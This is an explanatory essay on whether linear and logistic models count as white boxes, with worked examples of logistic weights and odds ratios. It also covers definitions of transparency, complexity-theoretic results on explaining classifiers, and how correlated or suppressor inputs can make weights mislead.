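# Whether linear, logistic and other very simple neural networks are white boxes, and what sparsity adds to reading off the influence of inputs

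## Linear and logistic models as one-layer networks, and what "white box" means

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, called its weight, and adds up the results to make a prediction. A logistic model turns the same kind of sum into a probability. Both are standard statistical tools, and both are also the smallest possible neural networks. People commonly call a large network a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. They call linear and logistic models white boxes because the weights seem to show directly how much each input matters.

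Linear models are usually considered white boxes, meaning that they need no separate explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining AI systems, takes this view and describes deep networks as more accurate on hard tasks but opaque. According to the survey, the size of a weight in a linear model gives the strength of an input's influence and its sign gives the direction, though correlated inputs make this reading unreliable. Interest in white boxes comes largely from fields such as healthcare and finance, where someone has to answer for decisions that a model helped to make. The credit-scoring company FICO, for example, trained its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which examines whether linear models deserve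 their reputation for being interpretable.

If a linear model is both a white box and a neural network, then being a neural network does not by itself make a model a black box. The difference must come from something that changes between three weights and three billion. Two possibilities are the number of weights and the intermediate steps that larger networks add. Sparsity affects both. A sparse model has most of its weights at exactly zero, so a reader has fewer numbers and connections to follow. This does not necessarily mean the reader can learn more about the influence of each input.

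### The two models and their place among neural networks

A linear model with n inputs has the form

score = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the inputs, also called features, such as an age or the brightness of a pixel. The w's are the weights, and β is the intercept, which is the score when every input is zero. A training procedure adjusts the weights and the intercept to fit a set of examples, and they stay fixed afterwards. In linear regression, the score is the prediction, such as a price.

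An input's contribution is easy to confuse with its influence. The contribution is the amount the input adds to the score in a particular case, which is its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ. The influence is the change in the output when that input changes and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, raising xᵢ by one changes the score by wᵢ, whatever the inputs' starting values.

The logistic model handles yes-or-no questions. A score can be any number, positive or negative, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so the model passes the score through the sigmoid function:

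p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores give probabilities near 0. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that the curve is nearly straight around zero and flattens towards both ends. This flattening causes most of the difficulty in interpreting a logistic model.

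A neural network is built from units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add an intercept (which computer scientists call a bias) and apply a function to the result. A single unit is a logistic model if that function is the sigmoid, and a linear model if no function is applied. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents linear regression as a single-layer network in which every input connects directly to the output and only the output is computed. *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference*, a review for the social and health sciences, treats logistic regression as identical to a neural network that has no hidden layer and uses the logistic function.

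Authors count layers differently. In the 2024 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin count the output layer but not the inputs, which makes logistic regression a 1-layer network. Loe, Murray and Wu (2026), in *Neural Networks as Linear Regression*, an introduction for statisticians, draw linear regression as a network with one hidden layer of one node. The arithmetic is the same either way. They write that the layers are called "hidden" because neural network algorithms output predictions but not the estimated weights. Taken literally, this would make the same regression hidden in one software package and open in another, depending on whether the program prints the weights.

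A hidden unit more commonly means an intermediate value, computed from the inputs or from earlier units and passed on towards the output. Each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum and applies a function to it, often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hidden units let a network compute things that a one-layer model cannot. Jurafsky and Martin give the classic example of "exclusive or", where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with two hidden ReLU units can compute it, but Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit can. With hidden units, however, an input may reach the output along several paths, and no single number in the network is that input's weight.

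### A logistic model worked through

Take a logistic model with three inputs, a, b and c:

score = −2 + 1.2a − 0.8b + 0.1c

For a case with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, the contributions are 2.4, −0.8 and 0.3. Adding the intercept of −2 gives a score of −0.1, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.475, slightly on the "no" side of one half. Anyone can reproduce this calculation with a pocket calculator.

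The odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, help describe the influence of a. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. In a logistic model, the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it is also called the log-odds. UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* sets out the algebra that connects the score with the probability. The odds are e raised to the power of the score, and the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. For the case above, the odds are 0.905 and the probability is 0.905 / 1.905, or 0.475 again.

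Now let a vary while b stays at 1 and c at 3.

| a | Score (log-odds) | Odds | Probability | Rise in probability from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0.082 | 0.076 | |
| 1 | −1.3 | 0.273 | 0.214 | 0.138 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.905 | 0.475 | 0.261 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3.004 | 0.750 | 0.275 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 9.974 | 0.909 | 0.159 |

Each one-unit increase in a adds 1.2 to the score and multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or about 3.32. Its effect on the probability varies. Raising a from 2 to 3 lifts the probability from 0.475 to 0.750, while raising a from 0 to 1 lifts it only from 0.076 to 0.214, about half as much. The effect also depends on b and c, even though the model has no term that combines them with a, because they help determine where on the curve a case starts.

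The factor of 3.32 is an odds ratio, which is a ratio of two odds. Jurafsky and Martin instead use "odds ratio" for p/(1−p) itself, which most statisticians call the odds. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, keeps the two terms separate and describes weights on the log-odds scale as "difficult to comprehend".

Applied researchers therefore often translate weights into changes in probability. For a very small change in an input, the probability p changes at a rate equal to the weight times p(1 − p). *A novel investigation of the influence of corporate governance*, a study of firms' credit ratings, derives this formula and evaluates it with every input at its average. In the running example, the rate per unit of a is 1.2 × 0.475 × 0.525, or about 0.30, when a is 2, and 0.084 when a is 0. Neither figure quite matches the table, because the table shows changes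 over whole steps and the rate varies within each step. Since p(1 − p) is never larger than 0.25, the rate for this weight cannot exceed 0.30.

Another option is to compute the effect for each case and average the results. *Cultural proximity reveals a local premium in collective memory* reports such averages because log-odds are hard to read. It gives the average difference in the probability of answering a question about a well-known figure correctly between players who share the figure's country of birth and players who do not. Norton and Dowd, in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models* (2018), generally prefer average effects on probability to odds ratios for communicating results. They make an exception for case–control studies, where researchers pick participants by outcome, which makes the overall probability in the sample artificial.

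An average effect is easier to understand than a log-odds weight, but it depends on both the model and the set of cases averaged. For the two starting points a = 2 and a = 0, the average rise is about 0.21, although neither point has a rise of that size. The weight of 1.2 holds for every case, but it describes the change in the score, while a lender or a doctor will usually want to know the change in the probability.

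Weights and contributions can rank the inputs differently. Jurafsky and Martin work through a model that judges whether a film review is positive. The presence of an exclamation mark has a weight of 2.0 and the logarithm of the review's length has a weight of 0.7, so the exclamation mark ranks well ahead by weight. But their sample review has no exclamation mark and a log-length of 4.19, so the exclamation-mark input contributes nothing to the score and length contributes 2.93, more than any other input except the counts of positive and negative words. Neither ranking is wrong, because the weights describe the model in general and the contributions describe this one review.

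### What people mean by a white box

Whether the three-input model counts as a white box depends on what the phrase means, and different professions mean different things by it.

For people who audit AI systems, "white box" describes access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system. An auditor who has it can inspect the weights, the intermediate values and the gradients (the rates at which outputs respond to small changes), and can also train the system further. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. The paper puts training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating incidents that involve AI systems, also includes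 the training data and the pipeline that produced the model in white-box access.

The difference between these definitions matters even for a linear model. Someone who has the weights but not the data cannot tell how widely each input varies or which inputs are correlated, and both affect what can be concluded from a weight.

"White box" can mean that a person has access to a model's internals, whether or not they understand them. In this sense, a logistic model that a lender keeps secret is a black box to a rejected applicant, while a network with billions of weights is a white box to anyone who can download them. Engineers also use the term for a model derived entirely from theory, with no fitting to data, which would exclude an ordinary regression.

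Researchers who work on explaining models usually use "white box" to mean that a person can understand the model from its own parts, which is a stricter requirement than having access to them. Lipton calls this transparency and divides it into three notions, which apply to the model as a whole, its components and how it was trained.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The running example passes easily because it needs only three multiplications, three additions and one sigmoid. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human ability leave room for disagreement over only a few orders of magnitude, and concludes that a large enough linear model fails the test. Two measures of the burden on the reader are the size of the whole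 model and the length of the calculation for a single case. These can differ greatly in a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, because a reader follows one branch and ignores the rest. They are almost the same in a dense linear model, where nearly all the weights are nonzero, because each prediction uses every weight whose input is not zero.

Decomposability requires each input, weight and step of the calculation to have its own intuitive meaning. The running example fails as it stands, because nobody can say what the weight 1.2 means without knowing what a is. If a is a borrower's number of late payments and the model predicts default, the weight means that each further late payment, with the other inputs unchanged, multiplies the odds of default by 3.32. If a were instead a blend of forty other measurements, the arithmetic would be just as easy, but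 the weight would no longer have such an intuitive meaning. Lipton notes that decomposability rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs, however simple their form.

Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Lipton observes that for linear models, people understand the shape of the error surface, meaning how the error changes as the weights change, and can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. No comparable guarantee exists for deep networks. Loe and colleagues add that the formula for the best weights in a linear model requires, among other things, that the inputs are not collinear, meaning that no input is an exact combination of the others. They write that once a network has hidden layers, quite different sets of weights may produce the same predictions. This also matters for interpreting the weights, because a reader who finds a meaning in one set needs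 some reason to prefer it to another that gives identical predictions.

These notions don't specify what a person is supposed to understand. In *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of simple models, Räz (2024) distinguishes several possible objects of understanding. One is the function the model computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Another is the process by which the model arrives at those outputs. A third is the world, when someone uses the model to learn about whatever the data describe. Räz concentrates on the function, and more on the function as a whole than on single predictions.

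In a linear model, the weights used to calculate the output also determine how it responds to each input, so knowing the model's inner workings is almost the same as knowing its function. This is no longer true once a network has hidden units. An engineer can learn a good deal about such a network's function by plotting its output over a range of inputs, without knowing how the units produce it, and can also know every weight yet have no idea what the plot would look like.

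The distinction between the model and the world is more fundamental, and it applies even to the simplest models. Lipton describes a model, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct as a description of the data, because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively and they died less often. Anyone reading the model would have learned something true about the function it computed. But a hospital that concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk, and sent those patients home, would have put them in danger.

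Räz uses this division to answer part of Lipton's criticism. Lipton objects that the weights of a linear model can change with the choice of inputs. Räz accepts this but treats it as a problem about understanding the world through the model, which leaves the function of a given trained model as clear as before. That reply seems right, but it doesn't help users who wanted to learn about borrowers or patients from the weights. Räz also treats understanding as a matter of degree, which declines as the number of inputs grows. This has a practical advantage, since nobody then has to specify the exact number of weights at which a model stops being a white box.

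### Sparse weights, sparse inputs and sparse activations

"Sparse" has several meanings too. A model has sparse weights when most of its weights are exactly zero. Small weights do not count, because a connection with a weight of 0.001 still transmits some signal, and a reader has to decide whether to ignore it. A model is sparse in its inputs when its output depends on only a few of them. Räz uses the word in this second sense, and mentions the lasso, a fitting method that sets some weights to zero, as a way to make models with many inputs easier to interpret.

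In a one-layer model, having few nonzero weights is the same as using few inputs, since each input has exactly one weight and setting it to zero removes the input. This is no longer true once a network has hidden units. A network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units has 1,000 weights between the inputs and the hidden layer. If each input keeps only one of its ten connections, 90% of those weights are zero, yet all 100 inputs can still affect the output. Another network might ignore 97 of its inputs but have dense connections everywhere behind the remaining three. The second network makes it easier to see which inputs matter, though the first might be better for tracing how an input acts.

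Dropout, a common training technique, can be confused with sparsity because it also involves zeros. Loe and colleagues describe it as setting a random share of the parameters to zero in each round of training. Those zeros are temporary, so the finished network can be fully dense.

Activations are the values that the hidden units take for a particular case, and they are sparse when most of them are zero. ReLU outputs exactly zero for every unit whose weighted sum is negative, so even a network with dense weights can have sparse activations. Which units are zero changes from case to case, whereas a zero weight is zero for every case. Sparse weights therefore reduce the size of the whole model, while sparse activations reduce the part of it that a reader must follow for one prediction. Lipton distinguishes the same two burdens under simulatability. A one-layer model has no hidden units, but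 an input of zero similarly adds nothing to the weighted sum, as with the missing exclamation mark in the film review.

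## The case that linear and logistic models are white boxes

The case for calling linear and logistic models white boxes starts from their short formula, which lets a reader work out how the model will treat any input, including inputs nobody has tried. Räz explains which features of the formula make this possible. Other writers have drawn practical conclusions from it, and since 2020 computer scientists have tried to prove that linear models are easier to interpret than networks with hidden layers.

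### Four properties, with and without the sigmoid

Räz gives four reasons why people find linear models interpretable: their flat shape, the direct meaning of their weights, their additivity, and the constant effect of each input. He 

covers models that predict a quantity, such as a price, and leaves classification to later work. All four properties also hold for a logistic model's score, but not all of them hold for its probability.

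The graph of a linear model is a straight line for one input, a tilted plane for two, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, for more. The sigmoid in a logistic model bends the plane into an S-shaped surface. But cases with the same probability also have the same score, so they still lie on a straight line or plane. The sigmoid therefore leaves the boundary between "yes" and "no" flat.

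Each weight measures how strongly its input affects the score. It doesn't give the size of the effect on the probability, but its sign still gives the direction, because the sigmoid is always increasing. Trade-offs between inputs are also the same for the probability as for the score. In the earlier example, score = −2 + 1.2a − 0.8b + 0.1c, raising a by 1 and b by 1.5 leaves both unchanged.

Additivity means that inputs do not interact, so the amount that one input adds does not depend on the others. The score is additive, but the probability is not. In the earlier table, where b was 1, raising a from 2 to 3 raised the probability by 0.275. With b at 4, the same step raises it by only 0.138. Räz also discusses generalized additive models, which replace each weight with a curve and may pass the sum through a further function. A logistic model is a simple example, with straight lines as the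 curves and the sigmoid as the further function.

According to Räz, only linear models respond to a given change in the same way everywhere. Someone who knows how a linear model responds at one point therefore knows how it responds at every other point. A decision tree's output in one region, by contrast, gives no information about its output in the next. In a logistic model, the constant odds ratio is enough to infer the model's behavior at other points from its behavior at one. Suppose a person can query the three-input model but cannot see its weights. With every input at zero, the probability is 0.119, a score of −2. Raising input a to 1 gives a probability of 0.310, a score of −0.8, so the weight of a must be 1.2. Two more queries give the weights of b and c, which completes the model.

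With the sigmoid, an input thus no longer has a constant effect on the probability, but most of the other properties that make a linear model interpretable remain. Räz concludes that interpretability varies along four dimensions: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how curved its response to a single input is, and how complicated the interactions are. Deep networks do badly on all four. Linear models do well on curvature and interactions whatever their size, but one with thousands of inputs has no advantage in number of inputs or model size.

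### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Black-box models already influence decisions in healthcare and criminal justice. Rudin argues that explaining them, which many people hoped would make their use acceptable, is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm.

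An explanation produced after training is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about the model. Räz points out that methods for explaining single predictions rely on local, linear approximations, which describe a network near one case as if it were a linear model. The description may fail a short distance away, and the person relying on it may have no way to notice. For a linear model, the same description is exact and holds for every input.

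Rudin also proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin and colleagues, 2021) restates this rule. It places a demanding burden of proof on the deployer, who must show that no such model exists, and Rudin and colleagues expect that black boxes would rarely meet it.

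Räz cites Rudin for the view that interpretable models often lose no accuracy, and prefers them to explained black boxes only when other things, particularly accuracy, are equal. That condition is easier to accept for a credit score based on a few meaningful inputs than for a task on which linear models do much worse than deep networks. Rudin's argument applies to all inherently interpretable models, so it supports using a linear model if that model is interpretable. Someone who doubts that it is, as Lipton does for very large linear models, will need a different argument.

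### Questions that are easy for a linear classifier

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, test interpretability without relying on intuition. They ask precise questions about a model's decisions and study how the computing time needed to answer them grows with the model's size. If a question is provably easier to answer for linear models than for multilayer networks, linear models count as more interpretable with respect to that question.

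In their setting every input is 0 or 1, and a linear classifier outputs "yes" when its score is zero or more. A logistic model that outputs "yes" when its probability is one half or more makes the same decisions, because the sigmoid turns a score of zero into one half. The results therefore also cover logistic models.

They introduce their questions with a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. An author whose paper the journal has rejected might ask for the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. The author might also ask which facts about the paper were enough to sink it, whatever the rest of it was like, or what share of papers with a certain feature the journal accepts. A small classifier shows what these questions involve:

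score = 5 + 3x₁ − 5x₂ − 2x₃

The weights and the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 come from one of their proofs; the intercept of 5 is added here. The score for this case is 6, so the output is "yes".

The **smallest change** is the fewest inputs someone must flip to change the output. Flipping x₂ lowers the score by 5, flipping x₁ lowers it by 3, and flipping x₃ raises it by 2. Barceló and colleagues call these amounts (5, 3 and −2) the importance of each input. Flipping x₂ alone leaves a score of 1, which is still a "yes". Flipping x₁ as well brings the score to −2, so the smallest change is two flips.

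A **smallest sufficient set** is a set of as few inputs as possible that, when held fixed, guarantees the output whatever values the other inputs take. Here it contains just one input, which can be either x₂ or x₁. Holding x₂ at 0 is enough because the lowest possible score is then 3, and holding x₁ at 1 is enough because the lowest possible score is then 1.

Counting completions means fixing some inputs and counting how many settings of the rest give a "yes". With x₃ fixed at 1, three of the four settings of x₁ and x₂ give a "yes". If x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability of a "yes" is 0.75.

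In any linear classifier, the smallest change and the smallest sufficient set are easy to find by sorting the inputs by importance. To find the smallest change, a computer flips inputs from the top of the list until the output changes. To find the smallest sufficient set, it fixes inputs from the top of the list until no setting of the others can change the output. Additivity guarantees that both methods work, because flipping an input has the same effect whichever others have already been flipped.

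### Why the same method fails with hidden units

Barceló and colleagues use a well-known problem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, to prove that the smallest change is hard to find in a multilayer network. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line, and finding the smallest one is hard in general. They build a network from a graph, with one input for each point, in which the smallest change is also the smallest vertex cover.

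A seven-point graph is enough to show the difficulty. A hub connects to three middle points, and each middle point connects to its own tip, which makes six lines. Each line has a hidden unit that computes ReLU(1 − u − v), where u and v are the inputs at the line's two ends. The unit is 1 if both inputs are off and 0 otherwise. The score is 0.5 minus the sum of the hidden units, so the output is "yes" only when every line has at least one end on.

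| Inputs switched on | Hidden units equal to 1 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −5.5 | no |
| One tip | 5 | −4.5 | no |
| One middle point | 4 | −3.5 | no |
| The hub | 3 | −2.5 | no |
| The hub and two middle points | 1 | −0.5 | no |
| All three middle points | 0 | 0.5 | yes |

The hub has the largest effect by itself, followed by the middle points, so the sorting method would switch on the hub and two middle points. The output would still be "no", but switching on the three middle points instead would change it. Sorting fails because it requires the effects to be additive, and the hidden units make them overlap. A middle point adds 2 to the score when the hub is off, but only 1 when the hub is on.

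A computer can try all 128 combinations of seven inputs, but this soon becomes impossible as inputs are added, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. The problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would lead to a fast method for every problem in NP.

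Finding the smallest sufficient set in a multilayer network is harder still, because even checking that a proposed set is sufficient can mean searching through the settings of all the other inputs. The problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is larger than NP.

Counting completions is hard for linear classifiers as well as multilayer networks, since in both cases it is complete for #P, a class of hard counting problems. But Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can quickly approximate the count for a linear classifier, or find it exactly if the weights are whole numbers of moderate size. Neither is true of multilayer networks under standard assumptions. They do not rank linear classifiers above or below decision trees overall, because counting is easier for trees and finding the smallest sufficient set is easier for linear classifiers.

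### Shallow against deep, and the assumptions behind the proofs

These hardness results apply even to networks with only a few layers, so they cannot show that a deep network is harder to interpret than a shallow one. To show that, Barceló and colleagues use parameterized complexity, which measures how the running time depends on one part of the problem, a small number k. A computer can find a vertex cover of k points in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. Finding a clique, a set of k points all joined to one another, seems to be much harder, because every known method takes time proportional to the size of the graph raised to a power that grows with k.

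Researchers sort the harder problems into levels by the depth of the logical circuits that describe them. Barceló and colleagues use a version of these levels in which the circuits are made of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. They place the smallest-change question for networks of different depths within these levels, and conclude that networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 36. The next pair their formula gives is 9 layers and 45. The theorem covers only networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, and it does not compare 6 layers with 7, or one hidden layer with two.

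All of these comparisons rest on unproved assumptions. Linear classifiers have an advantage in finding the smallest change and the smallest sufficient set only if P ≠ NP, which almost all researchers believe. If P equalled NP, both questions would be easy for multilayer networks too. The result on depth assumes that each level of the majority hierarchy contains problems that the level below does not.

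None of the theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP that was refuted in October 2026. ETH held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with a faster algorithm, Anthropic in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time, so they do not settle P versus NP.

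The refutation removes one reason to believe the assumptions of parameterized complexity. ETH implies the most basic of them, FPT ≠ W[1], which rules out an algorithm for finding cliques of size k whose running time has a power of n that does not depend on k. But *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that the consequences of ETH can still be true even though ETH is false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still treats FPT ≠ W[1] as the field's standard assumption and uses it to recover results that had depended on ETH. The assumption about majority circuits is separate, and the new algorithms do not refute it.

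ETH had also implied a minimum running time for vertex cover, and hence for finding the smallest change in a multilayer network. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that an older and weaker conjecture from 1990 gives nearly the same limit. For example, the conjecture rules out a running time of 2^(n^0.99), where n is the number of points in the graph or of inputs to the network. The refutation matters even less in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer.

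### One decision and all decisions

The sorting method answers questions about a single case. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, ask which inputs are sufficient for every case, meaning that their values always determine the output. In the classifier with weights 3, −5 and −2, one input was enough for the case above, but all three are needed to cover every case, because the output is "no" only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, and flipping any one of these changes it.

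Bassan and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, a computer can find the smallest sufficient set in polynomial time for one case, but that the question is coNP-complete for all cases at once. coNP is the counterpart of NP in which a computer can quickly check a "no" answer, and its complete problems have no fast solution unless P = NP. A classifier with four inputs shows where the difficulty comes from:

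score = 4x₁ + 6x₂ + 10x₃ + x₄ − 9

Switching on x₄ always adds 1 to the score but never changes the output. It would change the output only if the other inputs added up to exactly 8, and their possible totals are 0, 4, 6, 10, 14, 16 and 20. If the intercept were −11 instead of −9, x₄ would change the output whenever the others added up to 10. For a large classifier, deciding whether an input ever matters can therefore mean deciding whether some selection of numbers adds up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, on which Bassan and colleagues base their proof. It is hard when the numbers have many digits but fairly easy when they are whole numbers of moderate size, so a linear classifier with coarsely rounded weights largely avoids the difficulty.

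Bassan and colleagues take the result as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability, while Räz holds that understanding a linear model at one point is understanding it everywhere. These claims don't contradict each other, because they are about different outputs. Räz's claim is about the weighted sum, and the weight of x₄ shows how x₄ affects that score in every case. The theorem is about the yes-or-no decision, and no single weight shows whether x₄ can ever change it. A lender can therefore read how an input moves applicants' scores directly from its weight, but showing that the input never decides an application may require a hard calculation, even when every weight is known.

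In neural networks and decision trees, by contrast, the smallest sufficient set is easier to find for all cases together than for one. A single case can have an enormous number of sufficient sets from which nothing can be removed, but there is only one such set for all cases together. As a result, multilayer networks and linear classifiers fall into the same complexity class on the global question, and Bassan and colleagues conclude that hidden layers make sufficiency harder to establish for single decisions but not for the model as a whole. This conclusion concerns worst cases, and the two kinds of model could still differ greatly in practice.

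All these questions also allow inputs to take any combination of values, including combinations that never occur because the inputs are correlated. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study explanations that count only realistic cases. Recognizing a realistic case may take a much more complex model than the classifier, and explaining the classifier then becomes about as hard as explaining that model. Trees and neural networks can sometimes avoid the need for a separate model by having one tree or network both classify cases and recognize realistic ones. Amir and colleagues prove that linear classifiers cannot do this, assuming P ≠ NP.

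### Fast answers and human understanding

A question that is easy for a computer may be too hard for a person. A computer can sort ten thousand inputs by importance in a fraction of a second, so the formal definition treats a linear classifier of that size much like one with three inputs. Yet nobody could step through its calculation in a reasonable time, as Lipton's simulatability requires. The definition also compares whole classes of model by their hardest members, though a particular network can be simple. For example, the seven-input network above is easy to understand for anyone who has seen the graph. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how well a formal notion of interpretability matches common beliefs about the subjective one. They do not claim to have found the right definition, and they note that the results depend on the questions chosen.

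The hardness results have clearer consequences for people than the ease results do. If no fast method can answer a question for every network, then neither a human expert nor explanation software can do so reliably. Software for large networks has to approximate, restrict itself to favourable cases or sometimes run for a very long time. Questions about a linear classifier's single decisions don't face this barrier, and a person can often check the answers by hand. In the three-input example, a person can confirm that two flips are necessary by noticing that the largest importance is 5 and the score is 6. A large multilayer network has no known general shortcut for ruling out every smaller change.

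Räz draws on a different idea of understanding, from the philosophers de Regt and Dieks, in which a person understands a model when they can roughly anticipate its behaviour without calculating. A reader who sees −0.8 next to b knows at once that more of b means a lower probability. Complexity theory does not measure this ability, though it is probably much of what people mean when they call a linear model a white box. Only experiments with people can establish how many weights a reader can handle in this way.

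## The case that a visible weight does not show an input's influence

Critics of the white-box label accept that a linear model's weights describe exactly how its score responds to each input. They object that people also take a large weight to mean that the input matters more than the others, or that it has something to do with the target (the quantity the model predicts), when the weight may show neither.

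### Too many inputs, or inputs with no clear meaning

Lipton disputes the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Very large linear models are not simulatable, and those with heavily engineered inputs are not decomposable, so a fairly compact neural network could be more transparent than such a model.

A model without hidden layers can have far more parameters than one with them. A text classifier with one input for each of 50,000 words has 50,000 weights and an intercept. A network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has only 61 parameters: 50 weights into the hidden layer, five out of it and six intercepts. Printed fifty to a page, the classifier's weights would fill a thousand pages, and the network's parameters would fit on two.

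The gap narrows when working through a single case by hand. A 30-word message uses at most 30 of the classifier's weights, because absent words add nothing, while the network needs up to 55 multiplications for every case. But an article with 500 different words takes longer with the classifier.

But being able to simulate a model is different from knowing how one input affects its output. A reader can look up the classifier's weight for "refund" and know what that word does to the score of any message. In the small network, each input acts through five hidden units, so someone could do all the arithmetic for a case and still be unable to say whether raising an input generally raises the output. Lipton's argument shows that people can't simulate large linear models, but it doesn't show that a compact network reveals more about any particular input.

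The point about engineered inputs is harder to answer. Linear models often need hand-made inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. Lipton cites earlier work on medical time series in which linear models came close to recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) only by giving up decomposability, the property that each part of a model has an intuitive explanation. A nurse can make sense of a weight on heart rate, but a weight on the ratio of two moving averages of heart rate is much harder to interpret, even though it is just as visible. Lipton describes a trade-off between the linear model, whose training is better understood, and the network, whose inputs people can understand.

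### Inputs that carry the same information

Even in a small model with familiar inputs, the weights can mislead if the inputs are correlated. Suppose two rulers measure the same length, giving x₁ and x₂, and the target is twice that length. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 will predict well.

| Readings | Weights (2, 0) | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (5, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 10, x₂ = 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
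| x₁ = 10.1, x₂ = 10 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| x₁ = 10, x₂ = 0 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

As long as the rulers nearly agree, the three models give almost the same outputs, so the data give little reason to prefer one. Yet raising x₂ alone by one leaves the first model's output unchanged, adds 1 to the second's and subtracts 3 from the third's. Each weight correctly describes how its own model uses x₂, but the −3 doesn't show that longer objects have lower targets, nor does the 0 show that the second ruler carries no information.

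The general formula for two inputs shows where this instability comes from. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, a paper for medical researchers, gives it for variables rescaled to a standard deviation of 1:

weight of x₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two inputs with the target, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The weight of x₂ has the same form with r₁ and r₂ swapped. When r₁₂ is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero, so a tiny change in the numerator can change the weight greatly. With r₁₂ = 0.99 and both inputs correlated 0.90 with the target, both weights are 0.45. If r₁ rises by only 0.01, to 0.91, which could happen by chance in a new sample, the weight of x₁ becomes 0.95 and the weight of x₂ becomes −0.05.

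Weaker correlations can also cause a weight to change sign when the analyst adds or drops inputs. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight of vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. If frail people get vaccinated more often and no other input records frailty, the vaccination weight partly reflects their frailty.

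### Inputs that only cancel noise

An input can receive a large weight even though it is unrelated to the target. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a minimal example from brain recording. One channel picks up the brain signal of interest, s, together with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. A second channel picks up only the disturbance:

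x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d
target = s

The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Judged by the size of their weights, the two inputs look equally important. But if s and d are independent, x₂ alone contains no information about the target and helps only by removing the disturbance from x₁. If s and d also have the same variance, x₁ alone explains half of the variation in the target, and the two inputs together explain all of it.

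The formula for two inputs gives the same result. If x₂ is uncorrelated with the target, r₂ is zero and the weight of x₂ is −r₁₂r₁ / (1 − r₁₂²), which is nonzero whenever x₁ is correlated with both x₂ and the target.

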